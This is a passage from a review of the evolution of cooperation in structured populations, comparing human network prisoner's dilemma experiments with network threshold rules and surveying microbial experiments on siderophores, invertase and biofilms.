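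### Do payoffs and neighbour numbers explain the difference?

The Spanish games have no single b and c, but the rule has a version for other prisoner's dilemmas. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The equivalent of b/c is

(R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. For payoffs of 7, 0, 10 and 0 it is 17/3, or about 5.7.

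The next table compares these values with the exact death–birth threshold for networks of each size.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Declined |
| Zaragoza, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Declined |
| Yale | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stable |
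| Online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Online | About 24 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Declined |
| Online | About 24 | 4 | 2 or 4 | 5.5 | Declined |
| Online | About 24 | 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 10.9 | Declined |

The rule fits every row except Zaragoza. It also fits the experiment by Suri and Watts, for which Rand and colleagues calculate an effective b/c of 2.67 with five neighbours.

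Rand and colleagues discount the Zaragoza experiment because it used only one network of each kind and its players were high-school students, who may have experimented more. Having only one network of each kind makes it harder to estimate how much results would vary between sessions. Still, cooperation among more than 600 people roughly halved on each network, and chance seems unlikely to have produced nearly the same decline twice. Rand and colleagues also discount an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel because the players had to work out the payoffs for themselves. Cooperation did not stabilise in that experiment, which had a b/c of 5 and four neighbours.

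The length of play may matter more. In Madrid, cooperation took about 25 rounds to settle, but the online game lasted only 15. The 50-round game at Yale had only two neighbours per player. The evidence for stable cooperation with four neighbours therefore comes from four 15-round online sessions, on rings instead of square grids. Their b/c of 6 was also close to the threshold, which it exceeds only with more than 20 players. Online sessions had between 15 and 34 players.

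It is also unclear why the rule should work for people, because it depends on players copying successful neighbours, and people in the grid experiments showed little sign of doing so. Rand and colleagues suggest more simply that when b exceeds kc, help from a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating, so people who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose out can continue. This doesn't explain the Zaragoza experiment, where cooperation declined even though cooperators could never earn less than zero.

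### Repeated play with the same neighbours

Players in the simulations have no memory and do not plan ahead, but people who meet the same neighbours for dozens of rounds can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. Fixed positions therefore allow both clustering and reciprocity, and reshuffling removes both. If cooperation differs between fixed and reshuffled groups, it is unclear whether clustering or reciprocity sustained it.

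Reciprocity strongly supports cooperation in small groups. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales report repeated games in groups of two to five. In pairs, cooperation fell at first and then rose above 80 per cent, but larger groups behaved differently. On a network, a player must act the same way towards all neighbours, so retaliating against one defector means refusing to help the others too. Reciprocity therefore becomes harder as the number of neighbours grows.

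The Madrid experiment also showed signs of reciprocity. During the reshuffled stage, the number of players who always defected rose from 15 to 38. When neighbours became fixed again in the third stage, cooperation jumped from about 20 to 32 per cent before any new clusters could have formed. But in the German experiment, players responded to their neighbours' moves in the same way whether or not they would meet them again.

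Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play cannot explain their results by itself, because cooperation declined in the games with fixed neighbours where b/c was not above k. This decline shows that repetition is not enough to sustain cooperation, but a higher benefit and fewer neighbours also make reciprocity easier, so reciprocity should work best in much the same games as clustering. The experiments show that fixed neighbours can help people cooperate, but not how much of that help comes from the mechanism in the lattice models.

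### Players who can move

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people leave bad neighbourhoods. Twenty players at a time occupied an 8-by-8 grid and played with anyone in the surrounding cells. In each round they chose an action and could then move to an adjacent empty cell. Mutual cooperation earned each player 6 and mutual defection earned each 2. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 0, so b/c was 3, as in the German experiment.

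Cooperation fell from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. Small clusters of cooperators often appeared, but within a few rounds those on the edge grew tired of being exploited and either left or began to defect. Cooperators tended to move away from defectors, while defectors looked for cooperators. As players gradually gathered, their average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about 4, which made the ratio of benefit to neighbours less favourable to cooperation.

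Choosing partners directly seems to work better than moving around a grid, where a cooperator that moves away can't stop a defector from following it. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their connections often, but failed when they could do so only rarely. Players tended to cut ties with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

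### An untested prediction about sharing

Players kept their own earnings in all of these experiments, so none of them tested payoff sharing of the kind Wu and Yang proposed. Players in Suri and Watts's game divided their contributions among their neighbours, but not their earnings.

The German payoffs would suit such a test if players had to share half of their earnings. Cooperating with four neighbours costs 40 cents. The player would bear 20 cents of this and get back 15 as a share of the benefit, losing 5 cents overall, so self-interest alone would not favour cooperation in a single round. Wu and Yang's simulations nevertheless predict that many players on a large grid would cooperate with these payoffs, whereas cooperators would die out among strangers. Comparing fixed with reshuffled neighbours, both with and without sharing, would show whether sharing increases cooperation more when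 neighbours stay the same, although this comparison would not remove the influence of reciprocity.

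## Experiments with microbes

Clustering and reciprocity are easier to tell apart in bacteria and yeast than in people, because a cell inherits its strategy from its parent and cannot plan ahead. Researchers can also grow the same strains in a shaken flask, where the cells mix, or on a surface, where offspring stay close to their parents. The experiments confirm that relatedness favours cooperation and that local competition can cancel this effect. They do not yield a threshold for c/b, because researchers rarely measure the cost and the benefit in the same units.

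### How microbes cooperate

Most of these experiments use one of two cooperative acts. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can absorb it. Neighbouring cells can absorb this iron too, including cells that make no siderophores and so avoid the burden of making them. Baker's yeast makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations* explains that the splitting happens just outside the cell membrane, so some of the sugar leaks to other cells. Biologists call cells that benefit without contributing "cheats".

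In the donation game, all of the benefit goes to others, but a microbe can use part of what it produces. Randall and Griffin (2026), in *How social is social resistance?*, argue that even for enzymes that destroy antibiotics, a textbook example of bacterial cooperation, the benefit ranges from mostly private to mostly shared. How much is shared depends on where a cell keeps the enzyme and how the population is structured.

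A producer's neighbours bear none of the cost of making siderophores, whereas neighbours in Wu and Yang's model bear part of a cooperator's cost. Experiments with microbes can therefore test the effects of common descent and local competition, but not of the sharing fraction α.

### Varying relatedness and competition separately

Limited movement increases both relatedness and local competition. To separate the two effects, a team from Edinburgh and Bath grew *P. aeruginosa* in tubes in 2004 and controlled by hand which cells met and which competed.

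Each population filled 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of siderophore producers and non-producers. For high relatedness, the team started each tube with a single clone. For low relatedness, they used two clones per tube, so producers often shared a tube with non-producers. The cells grew for 24 hours, or about seven generations, before the team picked the founders of the next set of tubes. To make competition global, they pooled all the tubes and picked colonies at random, so tubes with more cells contributed more founders. To make it local, they took the same number of colonies from every tube.

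The team repeated this for six transfers, with four populations in each condition.

| Clones per tube | Competition | Change in the share of producers, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One | Global | Significant increase |
| One | Local | No significant change |
| Two | Global | Significant decrease |
| Two | Local | Significant decrease |

The method of transfer affects whether producers can spread. Suppose each tube holds one clone, half the tubes hold producers, and those tubes grow twice as dense as the others. If the team pools the tubes, producers rise from half of the population to two thirds in one transfer. If every tube contributes equally, so that competition is local, producers stay at half, apart from chance, however well they grow.

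With two clones per tube, non-producers increased relative to producers in every mixed tube. Pooling the tubes partly offset this, because some tubes contained only producers by chance and grew well, but producers still declined overall.

Relatedness made less difference when competition was local, as a model by the biologist Steven Frank predicts. In a standard version of this model, members of a group share a common resource and a fraction a of competition takes place within the group. The share of effort that individuals end up devoting to cooperation is

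ρ(1 − a)/(1 − aρ).

When all competition is global, this equals the relatedness, ρ. When half of competition is local, it is 0.60 at a relatedness of 0.75 and 0.14 at a relatedness of 0.25. When all competition is local, it is zero at any relatedness below 1.

The team checked that making siderophores reduces fitness when iron is plentiful and increases it when iron is scarce, but these checks do not give values for b and c. The non-producing strain was produced with ultraviolet light, which can damage many genes. Later sequencing of the mutant used in most siderophore experiments found mutations that affect other traits. Such mutations could distort the rise or fall of producers within a condition, but they are a less likely explanation for the differences between conditions, since all four used the same two strains.

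### Keeping cells and their products close together

*Limited dispersal, budding dispersal, and cooperation* (2009) tested Taylor's cancellation result more directly, again with siderophores in *P. aeruginosa*. Limiting dispersal did not favour producers, because stronger local competition offset the higher relatedness. Producers gained an advantage when cells dispersed in groups, which kept relatives together while spreading competition over a wider area.

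Another experiment from 2009 seems to contradict this. Researchers grew the same species in media of different thickness and found that producers did better relative to non-producers in thicker media. Cells moved less there, but so did the siderophores. The review *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic* argues that producers probably keep more of their siderophores in such a medium, which makes production less cooperative. If so, the two experiments are compatible, because thickening the medium changes who benefits from the siderophores as well as where cells live.

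The same pattern appeared over a much longer period when researchers let *P. aeruginosa* evolve for 1,200 generations in nine environments. Cheats became common only in liquid with little iron, while cells that made unusually large amounts of siderophore spread in very thick media.

How much leakage can cooperation tolerate? *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* applies to colonies of microbes the death–birth condition for spreading benefits, in which only the producer's own share and that of one random neighbour count. If only a small fraction λ of the benefit leaks out, selection favours production when

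b/c > 1 + λ(κ − 1)/κ,

where b is the total benefit and κ is the effective number of neighbours. With four neighbours and 10 per cent leakage, b/c has to exceed only 1.075.

Yeast leaks far more than this. The same paper puts λ at about 3 for the sugar that invertase releases, a value well outside the approximation's range. But we can apply the underlying condition to a large four-neighbour grid if we assume a unit of sugar is three times as likely to move to a neighbouring cell as to be absorbed where it is. The producer then absorbs about 30 per cent of the sugar and each neighbour about 7 per cent. Production is favoured if b/c exceeds roughly 2.7 (c/b below 0.38). The paper also predicts that cooperation does better in flat colonies than in three-dimensional ones.

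Cells can also evolve to keep more of the benefit. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew invertase producers together with non-producers for about 200 generations, and the producers became more common. In every parallel population, the producers had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably help them retain more of the sugar that invertase releases. Keeping more of the sugar changes the game's payoffs and doesn't require cooperators to live next to one another.

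Relatedness also depends on how many cells start a new population, since fewer founders make its members more closely related. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, whose cells cooperate by sticking together in a layer called a biofilm. Every four days, a disturbance reduced each population to between a thousand and a hundred million cells, depending on the treatment. More cheats evolved when more cells survived, which fits the theory.

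### Yeast colonies that grow into empty space

When sucrose is the only food, the game between yeast cells that produce invertase and those that don't resembles the snowdrift game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* reports that 99 per cent of the benefit of invertase diffuses away from the producer, yet producers and non-producers coexist in well-mixed cultures. When producers are rare, the 1 per cent they keep gives them a large advantage, because non-producers have so little else to live on.

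In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) used a richer medium, in which cells that did not produce invertase could grow slowly alone. They also added cycloheximide, a drug that slows growth, and made only the non-producers resistant to it. A higher dose therefore acted like a higher cost of cooperating, although the drug did not increase the resources needed to make invertase.

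In shaken liquid, producers declined relative to non-producers at all four doses tested, from 50 to 150 nanomolar, even though pure producer colonies grew faster than pure non-producer colonies. Together, these results match a prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers then placed drops of mixed cells on a solid surface and let them grow for a week. Yeast cells can't move by themselves, so a colony expands only because growing cells push one another outwards. The producers' share of the colony first fell about as fast as it had in liquid, then rose. By chance, some stretches of the colony's edge came to contain only producers and others only non-producers. These stretches grew outwards into separate sectors, and the producer sectors widened as the non-producer sectors narrowed. Producers could spread even when they started as only 1 per cent of the population.

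To check that this depended on the benefit of invertase, Van Dyken and colleagues grew colonies on glucose, which yeast can absorb directly. On glucose, producers that started at 90 per cent declined whenever the drug was present.

Their explanation rests on how fast a population spreads into empty space, which is proportional to the square root of its growth rate. If non-producers grow at a rate of 1, pure producers grow at 1 + b − c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the edge of a producer sector advances about 18 per cent faster than that of a non-producer sector. Non-producers behind the front can still invade producers' territory, but only about a quarter as fast as the front moves away from them.

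Producer sectors advance faster whenever b exceeds c, but this does not guarantee that cooperation survives. Before sectors form, non-producers have the advantage in every mixed group, and producers may disappear from the front. Van Dyken and colleagues did not work out how high the cost can be before this happens.

Their simulations showed that sectors of cooperators need neighbouring sectors that they can overtake. Each site held a well-mixed group of up to 50 individuals, a tenth of them cooperators at the start. When the population expanded in single file, the chance that cooperators took over the front was never above 10 per cent, and it fell as the cost of cooperating rose. The chance was much higher on a strip 25 sites wide. By contrast, exact results for full populations with death–birth updating show that cooperators can bear a higher cost on a ring than on a square grid. The two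 findings don't contradict each other, because only the simulations had empty space to expand into and mixed groups at each site.

An expanding colony is an elastic environment in Taylor's sense, unlike the usual lattice, which is always full. Van Dyken and colleagues caution that cooperators' advantage lasts only while the colony is expanding. Datta, Korolev and colleagues also found that expansion helps cooperators, in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation* (2013).

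### A game that changes over time

Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied a different kind of cooperation in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Normal cells stop growing when food runs low, which helps the population survive. Certain mutants keep growing, which reduces the population's chances of long-term survival.

The researchers mixed the two types in shaken flasks to find out which game described the cells' interactions. They measured how much faster the mutants increased than normal cells, both when mutants were rare and when they were common. In the donation game, this difference would be c in both cases, but in the flasks it kept changing. On the first day, whichever type was more common tended to increase its share. The mutants then gained at any frequency, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but on the third and fourth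 days they had almost no advantage when common. From the fifth day they again gained in every flask.

The two types coexisted in a small habitat of 85 connected chambers, each a tenth of a millimetre wide. The mutants' share varied greatly between chambers but overall fluctuated around one half. Hol and colleagues attribute the coexistence to clusters that formed as cells grew on surfaces. Differences in food depletion are another possible factor, since their results suggest that the game depends on how much food is left, and food may have run down differently in the chambers than in the flasks.

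### When a surface makes little difference

Cells of the same type do not always end up together when they grow on a surface. In *Cooperative antibiotic response in coupled biofilm and planktonic E. faecalis communities*, Fernandes Martins, Guardiola-Flores and colleagues (2026) mixed two strains of *Enterococcus faecalis*, one of which breaks down the antibiotic ampicillin and so protects the other. After 24 hours, the biofilm on the bottom of the dish and the cells floating above it contained the same proportions of the two strains.

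Under the microscope, the strains appeared randomly arranged in the biofilm. A model with no spatial structure, fitted mostly to results at the lowest dose of ampicillin, also predicted the outcome at twice that dose, but was less accurate at three times that dose. In lattice models, cooperators benefit from forming clusters, but this biofilm had no clusters. The biofilm and the floating cells also shared liquid, so cells in one community could protect cells in the other.

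Spatial structure can also fail to protect one species from exploitation by another. *Context-dependent siderophore exploitability shapes microbial community structure* describes a three-species community in which *Pseudomonas putida* uses a siderophore made by another species, while its own siderophore limits the others' access to iron. *P. putida* came to dominate in liquid when iron was scarce, and it could also displace both other species on solid plates.

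*Uptake and leakage rates differentially shape community arrangement and composition* tests the graph models more closely, using two strains that each need an amino acid the other leaks. An earlier model of such communities treats growth as death–birth updating on a graph and uses pair approximation. It predicts that cells which absorb amino acids faster will form smaller single-strain patches, because they must be closer to their partners. The experiment confirmed this prediction, although the model ignores the outward growth of colonies. However, these strains benefit from neighbours of the other type, unlike cooperators in the donation game, which benefit from neighbours of their own type.

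Cheats can exploit such partnerships too. Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013), in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, engineered yeast strains that exchange nutrients, along with a cheat that takes nutrients without giving any back. The cheat was the stronger competitor, but a spatial environment favoured the cooperators, even though the cells could not recognise their partners. *Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* finds that cooperators' success also depends on when they first come into contact.

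Conditions that preserve cooperation may not be enough to restore it. In *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Granato and Kümmerli (2017) evolved bacteria that had partly lost the ability to make siderophores for about 200 generations in conditions known to favour cooperation. None of the 720 resulting clones they tested had returned to full production, even in environments with more spatial structure. In a lattice model, a defector can become a cooperator just by copying a neighbour, but a bacterium that has lost a cooperative trait may need particular mutations to recover it.
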